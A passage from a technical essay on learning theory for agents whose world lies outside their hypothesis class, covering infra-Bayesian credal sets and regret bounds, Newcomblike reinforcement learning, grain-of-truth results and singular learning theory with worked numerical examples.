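Infra-Bayesianism tries to do better by changing what a hypothesis is. Its basic ingredient is the credal set, which *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduces with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Each ticket pays $100 if a ball drawn from a given urn is a given colour. People usually value red and black tickets for the same urn equally, but value tickets for the second urn less. No prior can explain this. The probabilities of red and black sum to one, so a Bayesian's values for the two tickets on either urn must sum to $100.

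A credal set for the second urn could contain every chance of red from 40% to 60%. A buyer who values each ticket by its worst case would then pay $40 for either one, and $50 for a ticket on the first urn. In general, an agent with credal set C chooses the action a that maximizes

min_{P ∈ C} E_P[reward from a],

which is the lowest expected reward that any distribution in the set gives to that action.

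Gelb's betting example in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* shows where this caution can help. There are two yes-or-no questions, and all four combinations of answers are equally likely. In each round, a predictor called Omega asks one of the questions. Omega knows the answers and can foresee what its opponent will say. The opponent may decline to bet or bet on an answer, winning 1.1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong.

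Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his own answer has no influence on the truth or on which question he gets. Whichever question Omega asks, at least one of the two answers then has a probability of 1/2 or more, so Bob expects to gain at least 1/2 · 1.1 − 1/2 · 1 = 0.05 and takes the bet. But he would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time, and whenever he would be wrong on one, Omega asks that one. His actual average is

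1/4 · 1.1 − 3/4 · 1 = −0.475 per round.

Experience does not help Bob while he keeps his assumption. If he notices that "yes" usually loses and switches to "no", Omega starts asking questions whose answer is "yes".

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, also thinks that the four combinations are equally likely, but she leaves open how Omega chooses the question. Her credal set contains a distribution for every way in which that choice could depend on the true answers. Whatever answers she plans to give, in one of these distributions Omega asks a question she would get wrong whenever there is one. The worst-case value of betting is therefore −0.475, so she declines, which is worth 0. The example depends on Omega foreseeing the player's actual answers. A player who answered by tossing a coin that Omega could not predict would be right half the time and gain 0.05 per round on average.

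A credal set covers a single decision, so infra-Bayesians use laws for repeated decisions. A law gives each action a credal set for what happens next, and in the more general versions this set can also depend on a hidden state of the world. For example, the law "touching the stove burns your hand" does not restrict the weather. The agent plans as if an opponent, nicknamed Murphy, knew its policy and settled everything the law leaves open in the most harmful way. An environment obeys the law if its probabilities always lie within the credal sets. Within those limits, they may change over time or depend on the agent's past actions.

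Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define the regret of a policy π against a law M over T rounds as

T · max_a min_{P ∈ M(a)} E_P[reward] − min_{θ obeys M} E_{θ,π}[total reward].

The first term is the most that an agent who knew the law could guarantee itself. The second is what π earns in the worst environment θ that obeys the law. An environment can obey several laws at once, and an agent with low regret for all of them earns, on average, at least about as much as the highest of their guarantees. The true environment therefore doesn't have to be in the hypothesis class, as long as it obeys a law that is. The strength of the guarantee depends on the law, since every environment obeys the law "anything can happen", which guarantees almost nothing.

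### Which laws an agent can learn

A class of laws is learnable if some way of choosing policies brings the average regret per turn towards zero, for every law in the class, as the agent's time horizon grows. Some classes are not learnable. For example, if the agent's first move sends it permanently to heaven or hell, and two hypotheses differ on which move leads where, no policy does well under both. Neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of what to do when some mistakes are irreversible, and the learnability theorems assume that no mistakes are.

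With that assumption, the main classical results still hold. Any class of infra-bandits, which are laws whose credal sets depend only on the current action, is learnable. The agent can take the action with the lowest average loss so far and try the others less and less often. Murphy might keep the loss from a poor action low for a while, but once that loss increases, the action's average rises and the agent switches. Kosoy proved a similar result for laws with finitely many hidden states, provided that the agent can get from any state to any other whatever Murphy does.

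Kosoy's 2024 thesis also shows how fast an agent can learn such laws. In one example, a city sets its traffic lights every day. Residents of one neighbourhood drive to either the beach or the cinema, and the expected total number of trips is fixed but unknown. The split between the two can change from day to day for any reason, including how the lights are set. The proposed algorithm keeps a set of values for the unknown quantities that fit the data so far, and discards those that new outcomes contradict. It assumes whichever remaining values would allow the best guarantee, then acts to do as well as possible in the worst case under those values.

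The algorithm's regret over N rounds grows roughly as √N, so a hundred times as many rounds give ten times the total regret and a tenth of the regret per round. If the hypotheses are separated by a clear gap, regret grows only about as fast as log N. The theorem requires laws that fix some average outcomes exactly, such as the total number of trips, and that depend linearly on finitely many unknown parameters. The reward must also satisfy some regularity conditions. The restriction to exact averages matters because Kosoy found a family of laws built from inequalities for which the best achievable rate worsens as the number of dimensions grows.

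Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to a much wider range of problems. Their upper and lower bounds on regret don't match, but they determine when regret can grow more slowly than some power of T below 1. They also studied an agent that repeats the same finite-state task T times, starting afresh each time, and reduced the known growth rate of regret from about T^(2/3) to about √T. Their method estimates which laws hold by running a kind of prediction market, in which each law has a bettor who makes money if the law is true and the market's forecasts violate it. For a class of 1,000 laws, the forecasts' total error, in a standard measure of distance, stays below about 12 with 99% probability. The error grows only with the logarithm of the number of laws, as it does for a Bayesian mixture.

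These results compare the agent's reward with the best guarantee, which may be far below what the best action in hindsight would have earned. Appel and Kosoy justify this benchmark by citing an earlier proof that, for some problems of this type, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of the task. The results also assume that the credal sets are the same in each round or repetition, so an early mistake can't reduce what the agent can secure later. The √T method for repeated tasks is not computationally efficient, and nobody knows whether an efficient method could achieve the same rate.

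### Bad habits that laws do not rule out

An agent can have low regret against laws and still act badly when the light alternates. Suppose the agent loses 1 for each bad action, as before, and now also loses 3 for each turn the light is on. Under the law "anything can happen", Murphy's most harmful choice is to leave the light on all the time, so the agent loses 3 per turn whatever it does. If Murphy alternated the light to trigger the bad habit, the agent would lose an average of only 2.5 per turn, 1.5 from the light and 1 from the bad action. The habit therefore hardly affects the worst case, and the policy's total regret against this law is just 1. The habit doesn't cause high regret against other infra-bandit laws either. If a law keeps the chance of the light being on below 100%, the alternating pattern soon breaks, as it does in an ordinary bandit.

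In the real alternating environment, the policy's loss is 2.5 per turn, although 1.5 is achievable. Its guarantee still holds, because 3 is the lowest loss per turn that can be guaranteed under the only true law in its class.

More detailed laws can do better. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* returns to the square-free sequence and considers the law "the light is off on every turn divisible by 4 or 9, and anything can happen on the others". This law needs only finitely many states, and the square-free sequence obeys it. With the same costs, Murphy can keep the light on for two thirds of the turns, for an average cost of 2. About 61% of numbers are square-free, so if Murphy produces the square-free sequence, the agent's average cost is 1.82 for the light, plus 1 if the sequence triggers the bad action. A policy that takes the bad action on this sequence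 therefore has an average cost of 2.82 and a regret of at least 0.82 per turn, so low regret against the law rules it out. The infra-Bayesian approach is an improvement here, because a class of fully specified finite-state environments could not rule out such a policy.

The improvement depends on having a law that accounts for nearly all the good luck in the environment. An agent may have learned that a stove burns and still have no guarantee against touching it when there has been more good luck than any of its laws can explain. One proposed remedy is to add laws of the form "the stove burns, and the average loss from everything else is at most c". The difficulty is choosing the period to average over. If the period is fixed, an environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck, like the coin with runs of doubling length, eventually breaks the law. Averaging over the agent's whole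 life doesn't work either, because a law that refers to the agent's time horizon undermines the definition of learnability.

Morse-code promises can also fool an infra-Bayesian agent with a badly chosen prior. The essay concludes that the general guarantees so far are fairly weak, and that the next step is to work out how detailed the laws have to be.

### A simulated infra-Bayesian agent

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent for reinforcement learning. The agent keeps explicit lists of hypotheses and candidate policies and has no neural network. It handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no state that carries over between rounds.

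Such an agent needs a way to update a credal set on evidence without abandoning plans that it had good reason to make. The infra-Bayesian rule does this by including the expected reward, under each distribution, from events that did not happen. Suppose an event occurs, and the reward would have been 1 if it had not. One distribution gave the event a 10% chance and predicts a reward of 0 after it. Another gave it a 90% chance and predicts 0.5. The total expected reward is 0.1 · 0 + 0.9 · 1 = 0.9 under the first distribution and 0.9 · 0.5 + 0.1 · 1 = 0.55 under the second, so the second is the worst case, even though the first predicts a lower reward after the event. A distribution that gave the event a low probability therefore has less influence on the decision, somewhat as in Bayes' rule. When every credal set contains a single distribution, the rule is Bayes' rule, and in four ordinary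 two-armed bandits the infra-Bayesian agent's results were identical to those of a Bayesian agent.

The simplest test of worst-case behaviour was a choice between two arms whose chances of paying out could change at every step in unknown ways. Arm 1's chance always stayed between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2's between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose arm 2, which guarantees an average payout of at least 0.4. At worst, this loses 0.3 per round compared with the other arm, whereas always choosing arm 1 could lose 0.5. The Bayesian agents in the comparison were each certain of one extreme combination of chances, so some of them chose arm 1. Neither kind of agent learned anything during the test. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the permitted range would also have chosen arm 2.

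Another simulation used a version of Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1, and an opaque box holds $10 if a predictor expects the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. With a predictor of accuracy α, taking only the opaque box earns 10α dollars on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α, so taking only the opaque box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent made the best choice at every accuracy tested. It knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the result shows that it evaluated whole policies correctly, which is easier than discovering that a predictor exists.

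The most informative experiment had two arms that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent did not know which was which. In risky worlds, but not safe ones, the 0.7 arm also had a small chance of giving a catastrophic reward of −1,000. The Bayesian agents had a prior probability for the world being risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent had no such prior and planned for the worse case. Some Bayesian agents were greedy, always taking the action with the highest expected reward. Others used Thompson sampling, drawing a hypothesis at random from their posterior and acting as if it were true.

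| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior for "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
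| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than Bayesian agents with a bad prior, and exactly as well as a greedy Bayesian agent with a good prior. But its caution increased its regret in the mostly safe worlds. Each pull of the worse arm in those worlds adds 0.4 to regret, so the agent's median regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 pulls of that arm. The greedy Bayesian agent's median was one pull.

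The experiment tests a bad prior more than non-realizability. The Bayesian agents with the wrong prior gave the risky worlds a probability of 1%, so the truth was in their hypothesis class and they could have learned it eventually, but they had no evidence for it until a catastrophe occurred. Aryal and colleagues leave large hypothesis classes, continuous states and function approximation, which would include neural networks, to future work. They also note that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

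### When the environment responds to the policy

In Newcomb's problem, the outcome depends on an agent's policy as well as on its action, and deployed systems face less extreme versions of this. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of self-driving cars. A car could compare a careful and an aggressive style by choosing between them at random each day, without other drivers being able to tell which it has chosen. The comparison may well favour careful driving. But once many such cars are on the road and people know that they are always careful, drivers may start cutting them off.

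Bell and colleagues studied ordinary value-based learners, including Q-learning, in such environments. These learners estimate the long-run reward of each action from experience and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. If the estimates become accurate and the policy settles, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes is the best available given that the agent follows this policy. Otherwise, a better action would eventually have the highest estimate, and the policy would shift toward it.

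A ratifiable policy can be a poor one. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box contains 10 with a probability equal to the agent's own probability p of taking one box, and taking both boxes always adds the 5 in the transparent box. For any fixed policy, taking both therefore earns 5 more than taking one, and the learner will come to estimate this. But the policy's average reward is 5 + 5p, which is 10 for an agent that always takes one box and 5 for an agent that always takes both. Always taking both is the only ratifiable policy, so a learner that keeps exploring and settles on a policy ends up with half the reward it could have had. A learner that stops exploring might by luck keep taking one box, because it no longer finds out what taking both would earn.

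Some learners never settle on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, the agent must choose a city, and Death goes to the city where it expects the agent to be. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes its currently favoured action can't adopt that policy, so its favoured city keeps changing. Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-action problem in which even learners that mix their actions more smoothly almost surely never converge. Some value-based learners do, however, find the best policy in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the agent's policy, which is to play all three moves equally often.

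The theorem about ratifiable policies comes closest of the results in this area to covering neural networks. Bell and colleagues mostly consider learners that store their estimates in a table, but this proof requires only that the estimates converge to the true values. It also applies to a network trained to estimate action values, if the network's estimates converge. It does not cover training methods that adjust the policy without estimating the value of each action.

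### Putting other agents back into the hypothesis class

Another response to the problem is to restore realizability by finding a hypothesis class that contains the other agents. Such a class would be very useful because of a theorem by Kalai and Lehrer, described in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). The theorem applies to infinitely repeated games in which each player gives positive prior probability to the policies the others actually follow and plays optimally given its beliefs. Play in these games converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain much by changing only its own policy.

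*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why the condition is hard to meet. Suppose player 1's best policy is missing from the set that player 2 considers. Player 2 can add it, but this changes player 2's beliefs and therefore player 2's own best policy, which may now be missing from player 1's set. If player 1 adds that policy, player 1's best policy changes again, and so on. The set has to be rich enough from the start to contain the optimal policies of players who use that set.

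*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* builds such a set using reflective oracles, the imaginary devices that also appear in Kusum's work on prediction. The set contains every computable policy and the relevant Bayes-optimal ones. Players who don't know the game may never explore enough to correct a mistake if they play optimally given their beliefs, so the convergence result for that case uses Thompson sampling. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the approach to every computable game and shows that the strategies are limit-computable. A program can approximate a limit-computable strategy ever more closely, but it may not be able to compute how close it is.

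Meulemans and colleagues go further and include the agent itself in its hypotheses. Their agents predict their own actions along with everything else, so an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies, each expects the other to make the same choice, so both cooperate. Standard game theory recommends that both defect, which leaves both worse off. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the agents' hypothesis class contains the truth, they converge to a new kind of equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. They also prove that a suitable universal predictor exists, without relying on the reflective oracles used in earlier work.

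This work mainly contributes definitions and theorems, not tests on trained networks. Meulemans and colleagues propose their agents as an idealized model of current AI agents because foundation models, such as large language models, also predict actions and observations together. But they note that developers typically use the pretrained predictor only as a starting point for the policy, then train it on past rewards without using its predictions of the future to plan. The universal predictor also learns every computable universe, which by Putnam's argument no computable predictor can do. A trained network could therefore at best learn a much narrower class, and the theorems do not show that this class would contain the other agents the network meets.

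## Singular learning theory and proofs about training as Bayesian inference

The claim about weights is that training a network is roughly like drawing its weights from a Bayesian posterior. Even if that were exactly true, most of the classical theorems about posteriors wouldn't apply to neural networks. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe began to develop in the late 1990s, provides theorems that do, though for Bayesian learning rather than gradient descent.

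### Many weight settings, one function

The classical theory covers regular models, in which different parameter values give different predictions and the loss rises in every direction from its lowest point. With enough data, the posterior becomes a bell-shaped peak at that point. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls all other models singular, including neural networks and, in general, any model with layers or hidden variables.

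Networks are singular because many weight settings give the same function. Swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections doesn't change the function. If a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output.

The smallest example is a network that multiplies its input x by w₁ and then multiplies the result by w₂. Suppose its target is pure noise around zero, so the best output is always 0. Every setting with w₁ = 0 or w₂ = 0 achieves this, and these settings form a cross in the plane of weights. With a suitable scale for the inputs, the extra loss of any other setting is w₁²w₂². By contrast, a model without a hidden layer that outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for two unrelated inputs has an extra loss of w₁² + w₂², which forms a bowl with a single lowest point.

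### The learning coefficient

The two models have the same number of weights, but good settings are much easier to find by chance in the first. If each weight can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the share of settings within a permitted extra loss is as follows:

| Permitted extra loss | Bowl, w₁² + w₂² | Cross, w₁²w₂² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% |

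For a small permitted loss ε, this share is approximately a constant times

ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m is its multiplicity. When λ is lower, the good region shrinks more slowly as the standard rises, so a learner doesn't need to specify the weights as precisely. The bowl has λ = 1 and m = 1, and the cross has λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

Watanabe finds these numbers by changing coordinates until the loss is a product of even powers, such as u₁^(2k₁) · u₂^(2k₂), times a factor that is never zero. The change of coordinates also rescales areas, by a factor such as |u₁^(h₁) · u₂^(h₂)|. Then λ is the smallest value of (h + 1)/(2k) among the coordinates, and m is the number of coordinates that attain it. The cross already has the right form, with k = 1 and h = 0 for both weights, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. For the bowl, substituting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv gives a loss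 of u²(1 + v²) and an area factor of |u|. Since 1 + v² is never zero, only u matters. It has k = 1 and h = 1, so λ = 1 and m = 1. A theorem by Heisuke Hironaka guarantees that suitable coordinates exist for a very wide range of losses, though finding them can be hard.

In a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2. In singular models it can be much lower. One of Watanabe's examples is a small network with three weights a, b and c, whose extra loss is (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. Its λ is 3/4 instead of 3/2.

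### The free-energy formula

The main theorem concerns the probability that the Bayesian mixture over all weight settings gives to the data. Minus the logarithm of this probability is the free energy F, a name from physics for what is simply the mixture's total log loss. For n data points X₁, …, Xₙ,

F = −log ∫ φ(w) · p(X₁ | w) · … · p(Xₙ | w) dw = nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + R.

Here φ(w) is the prior density of the weight setting w, and p(Xᵢ | w) is the probability that the network with those weights assigns to the data point Xᵢ. The setting w₀ has the lowest expected loss on new data, and L is its average log loss on the observed data. R is a random remainder that does not grow with n.

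The terms after nL are the mixture's regret against w₀. With a finite list of hypotheses, the regret bound was a constant, but with continuous weights the regret grows with log n, at a rate determined by λ.

At n = 10,000, log n is 9.21 and log log n is 2.22, so the formula gives a regret of 9.21 for the bowl and 4.61 − 2.22 = 2.39 for the cross, before adding the remainder. Leaving out random variation in the data, the exact integrals give 9.45 and 3.01. If the two models started with equal prior probability and their best settings fitted the data equally well, the posterior odds would be about 630 to 1 in favour of the cross, even though both models have the same number of weights.

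The same comparison works for two regions of one network's weight space. Suppose the best setting in region A has an average loss 0.001 higher than the best in region B, but a learning coefficient 10 lower. Region B's loss term is then 0.001n lower and its precision term 10 log n higher, and these differences are equal at an n of about 117,000. With less data, the posterior favours region A, which is simpler but less accurate. Berk's theorem covers only the final outcome, where the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses nearest the truth. The free-energy formula also estimates how much data it takes before the posterior stops favouring a simpler but less accurate hypothesis.

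### What the theorem assumes

| Assumption | Does it hold for ordinary network training? |
|---|---|
| The data are independent draws from one fixed distribution | Roughly, for a shuffled training set. It fails for agents whose actions change their data |
| The learner has the exact posterior over weights | No |
| There are enough data for the remainder to be unimportant | Unknown, since the theorem sets no threshold |
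| The weights have a bounded range, and the log-probabilities are analytic (very smooth) functions of them | Not exactly. Many networks use units whose output has a sharp bend |
| The true distribution is realizable, or the model has relatively finite variance | It depends on the data, and nobody can check it directly for natural data |

Gradient descent violates the second assumption. It ends at one setting of the weights, which depends on where training started, the size of the steps and the order of the batches. It also moves only locally, so it may never reach a region that holds nearly all of the posterior probability. Experiments are needed to measure how much the resulting networks differ from draws from the posterior.

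The need for large n is a weakness even if the learner is Bayesian. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that Watanabe's remainder has no explicit bound at finite n, and develops a version of the theory that provides one. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that in networks with very many weights, the error at finite n can be enormous, perhaps exponential in the number of weights. It also objects that the theorem depends on the exact shape of the loss at its minimum, down to arbitrarily small details.

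Adding a millionth of the bowl to the cross shows why that matters. The loss becomes w₁²w₂² + 0.000001 · (w₁² + w₂²), which has a single best point, so λ is 1 instead of 1/2. Yet at n = 10,000 the addition changes the total loss of any setting by at most 0.02, and the regret is still about 3.0. Using the limiting value of λ would give an estimate of 9.2. That value closely approximates how fast regret grows only when n is far above a million.

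### When no weight setting is right

The last assumption in the table matters most for non-realizability. For a weight setting w, let f be the log-probability that the best setting w₀ gives to a data point minus the log-probability that w gives to it. The average of f over the true distribution is K(w), the extra loss from using w. Relatively finite variance means that there is a constant c such that

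average of f² ≤ c · K(w) for every w.

Under this condition, a setting that is nearly as good as the best must also make nearly the same predictions. Troiani and Murfet (2026) note in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* that the condition forces all the best settings to give the same distribution.

This condition fails for the earlier learner, which considers only a 40% coin and a 60% coin when the flips are fair. The two coins are equally good on average, so K is zero. But f is 0.405 or −0.405 on every flip, so the average of f² is 0.164, and no constant c can satisfy the condition. After 10,000 flips, the total losses of the two coins typically differ by about 40, which is more than four times log n. One coin's chance lead over the other then matters far more than anything λ measures. The same could happen in a network with room for only one of two equally useful features.

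Watanabe states that the condition holds if the true distribution is realizable or the model is regular, but may fail otherwise. Neural networks are singular, and for natural data probably no weight setting is exactly right, so the theorem is not guaranteed to apply to them. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) adds that the free energy behaves differently when the condition fails. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) notes that the analysis is then still possible but considerably harder.

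Some false models satisfy it. Suppose the network with output w₁w₂x is wrong only about the shape of the noise, and the true noise still averages zero for every input and has no extreme tails. Then the average of f² is at most a constant times w₁²w₂². Every hypothesis is false, but λ is still 1/2 and the formula holds. So singular learning theory covers some non-realizable problems, mainly those in which the best hypotheses all make the same predictions.

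### From weight settings to programs

Lucius Bushnaq's 2025 post *From SLT to AIT* drops the assumption that the data are independent draws from one distribution. AIT is algorithmic information theory, which studies program length and includes Solomonoff induction. The argument starts with a prior that makes all programs of some fixed length ℓ equally likely. A k-bit program can be extended to ℓ bits by adding ℓ−k junk bits that the computer never reads. At least 2^(ℓ−k) of the 2^ℓ possible strings therefore do the same thing as the k-bit program, which is a share of at least 2^−k. Short programs thus get more prior weight even though all strings are equally likely.

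By the usual regret bound, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any k-bit program in its class by at most about k bits. This remains true if the class includes only programs that run within fixed time and memory limits. If the process that generates the data exceeds these limits, the setting may be non-realizable, but the learner still does nearly as well as any program in the class.

Bushnaq then replaces programs with weight settings. Pick any setting w* and a tolerance ε. Let v be the share of the prior taken up by settings that closely imitate w*, so that on every possible input, the log-probability they give to each label is within ε of the one w* gives. These settings alone contribute at least v · e^(−nε) times the probability that w* gives to the labels, so

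total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of w* + nε + log(1/v).

This is the earlier proof with a volume in place of a prior weight. It holds for any n, however the inputs arise, and even if no weight setting matches the process that generates the labels.

For example, suppose a network assigns the label 1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−w₁w₂x)), with inputs and weights between −1 and 1, and let w* be a setting that always assigns 50%. Every setting with w₁w₂ between −0.0001 and 0.0001 matches w* to within ε = 0.0001, and these are about 0.1% of all settings. On any 10,000 inputs and labels, the mixture's total loss is therefore at most 1 + 6.9 = 7.9 above w*'s total loss of 6,931.

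The bound is relative to w*, so it is of little use if no weight setting predicts well. It is also weaker than Watanabe's formula where both apply. The learning coefficient depends on average error over the training distribution, while v depends on the worst error over all inputs, so fewer weight settings count as good. In the example, the regret bound grows roughly as log n, compared with ½ log n for independent data. Bushnaq left open how to estimate v for real networks.

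Bushnaq wanted a result about inputs unlike the training data, such as photographs of animals indoors after training on photographs taken outdoors. The bound covers such a change, but only for a learner that keeps updating. Suppose w* is nearly perfect on both kinds of photograph, and the bound limits the mixture's total regret to 1,000. If the mixture incurred no regret on the outdoor photographs, it could give the correct label a probability of only 1% on about 217 indoor photographs, adding about 4.6 to its regret each time. After that, its predictions would have to improve to stay within the bound. A deployed network whose weights no longer change could keep making the same mistake indefinitely.

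The proof also doesn't cover gradient descent. It works because the mixture always includes the settings near w*, whereas gradient descent may never come close to them. An earlier dialogue, *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, proposed that fitting a large function by gradient descent might roughly approximate Solomonoff induction, but Bushnaq admitted there that the argument involved "a lot of hand waving".

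### Are networks searching for programs?

Zach Furman's *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026) proposes a broader conjecture that deep learning succeeds because it is a tractable way to search for simple algorithms, composed of smaller parts, that explain the data. Furman describes the hypothesis as unfinished and in need of a formal statement. It is appealing partly because researchers have found recognizable algorithms inside trained networks, including one that does modular addition using Fourier transforms. In the discussion of the post, Furman expected gradient descent to build a program gradually, whereas Solomonoff induction weighs every program at once.

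A formal version would have to relate two priors, one over programs and one over weights. The easier half is showing that a mixture over programs predicts at least as well as a Bayesian neural network, up to a constant. Troiani and Murfet prove this for Solomonoff induction and a broad class of computable models. They construct a single program that picks a random small region of the weight space and generates data from the weights at its centre. The program keeps narrowing the region, fast enough that the error in the log-probability of the t-th data point is at most 1/t². These errors sum to at most π²/6, so the program assigns any data the same probability as the Bayesian network does, to within a factor of about 5.2. Since Solomonoff induction includes this program, its total loss exceeds the Bayesian network's by at most a constant on any data. If Watanabe's assumptions also hold, λ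 appears in an upper bound on the loss of Solomonoff induction.

The converse matters more for networks, but it remains a conjecture. It would mean that a Bayesian network predicts about as well as a mixture over efficient programs. Bushnaq thinks this is probably false for arbitrary architectures, since a family of polynomials would count as one. He tried and failed to prove it for transformers that write out intermediate steps. Unused weights are not quite as free as junk bits in a program, which can take any value. For instance, a strongly negative bias can keep a neuron inactive, but the bias then has to stay negative. A k-bit program may therefore take up much less than a 2^−k share of the weight space.

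Even the converse would not show that networks have all the properties of Solomonoff induction, because it would concern only total loss. Lattimore and colleagues' theorem about rules that cover part of the data, for example, does not follow from low total loss.

### Skalse's criticism

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalize to new data. The learning coefficient, λ, measures how much of the weight space gives nearly the same predictions, which need not match what anyone would call simplicity. Skalse uses polynomials to show this, and a similar example is a model that outputs (1 − w₁²w₂²) · x⁹, with weights between −2 and 2. It outputs x⁹ whenever either weight is zero, so λ for that function is 1/4. It outputs 0 for every input only when w₁w₂ is 1 or −1, so λ for the zero function is 1/2. Because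 a lower λ counts as simpler, x⁹ is simpler than the zero function by this measure.

The result depends on how the model maps weights to functions, and Skalse thinks researchers should study that mapping directly. The theorem relates λ to the posterior for any singular model, good or bad, so it cannot by itself explain why neural networks have a useful inductive bias.

In the comments, a researcher who works on the theory separated two puzzles. The first is how models with more weights than data points can generalize, when the classical penalty of (d/2) log n suggests that they shouldn't. The researcher thought singular learning theory came close to resolving this, apart from doubts about the large-n limit, relatively finite variance and the difference between gradient descent and the posterior. The second is why neural networks in particular generalize on natural data, and the researcher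 agreed that the theory was far from explaining this. Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism. Another commenter called the polynomial example pathological and expected low λ to correlate with simplicity in practice. Skalse agreed on both points but said the theory would need further assumptions to yield specific claims about which functions networks prefer.

Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that the study Skalse recommended is itself learning theory for singular models, and could be connected with the learning coefficient. On this view, the problem is that the theory does not currently provide what deep learning researchers want. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) suggests that looking only at functions would also miss differences between algorithms. It embeds the instructions of Turing machines, a simple formal model of computers,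 in a continuous space of "noisy" programs. Two algorithms that compute the same function can correspond to points where the loss has different shapes, so the posterior can favour one over the other.

For non-realizable learners, Skalse's objection means that to predict which false hypothesis a network will adopt, we would have to know which functions have a low λ in that architecture, not just that the posterior prefers a low λ.

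### Agents that act

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals et al., 2026) extends Watanabe's theorem from prediction to networks that choose actions. Each weight setting w specifies a policy, and its regret G(w) is how much less reward it earns on average than the best policy in the class. The paper replaces the posterior with a distribution proportional to φ(w) · e^(−nGₙ(w)), where Gₙ(w) is an estimate of G(w) from n episodes. Earlier versions of the policy may have produced these episodes, so the estimate gives an episode more weight if policy w is more likely to take the same actions. The free-energy formula then holds with regret in place of log loss.

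The extension drops the requirement that all data come from one distribution but still treats the episodes as independent, whereas in real training each policy depends on earlier episodes. The main theorem also assumes that no episode's total reward can exceed the best policy's average total reward from the same starting point. This holds if the environment is deterministic and some weight setting gives an optimal policy, but it can fail if outcomes are partly random.

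The experiment trained a network to move a mouse to a piece of cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in some episodes and could be anywhere in the others, and the researchers varied the proportion. Training often went through three stages. The mouse first moved up or left at random, then headed towards the top-left corner by a route that passed through the cheese if possible, and finally went straight to the cheese. At each change of stage, regret fell sharply and the estimated learning coefficient rose.

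To make such estimates, researchers flatten the posterior by raising the likelihood to the power 1/log n, sample weight settings from it near the trained one, and measure how much worse these settings are on average. Watanabe proved that a procedure of this kind recovers λ for large n. In the mouse experiment, the estimate also drifted down during the last stage of every run, while the policy hardly changed.

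Elliott and colleagues predicted the rises, but the rises do not show that training follows the posterior, since a procedure that learned one feature at a time could produce the same pattern. Elliott and colleagues leave open exactly how training relates to the posterior. The environment was also small enough for them to calculate the optimal reward exactly. The theory assumes a fixed environment, and its main theorem also assumes that the policy class contains an optimal policy. It therefore does not address the problems that motivated infra-Bayesianism, such as a world too complex for the agent to model or a predictor that responds to the agent's policy.

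### The connection in Kosoy's agenda

Kosoy proposes a link between the two theories through the choice of prior. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls for a "frugal universal prior", which would favour hypotheses with short descriptions and be rich enough to describe the real world. It must also be possible to find a nearly optimal policy for each hypothesis in a reasonable time, and to learn efficiently which hypothesis is right as long as no mistake is irreversible. Solomonoff's prior meets only the first two requirements.

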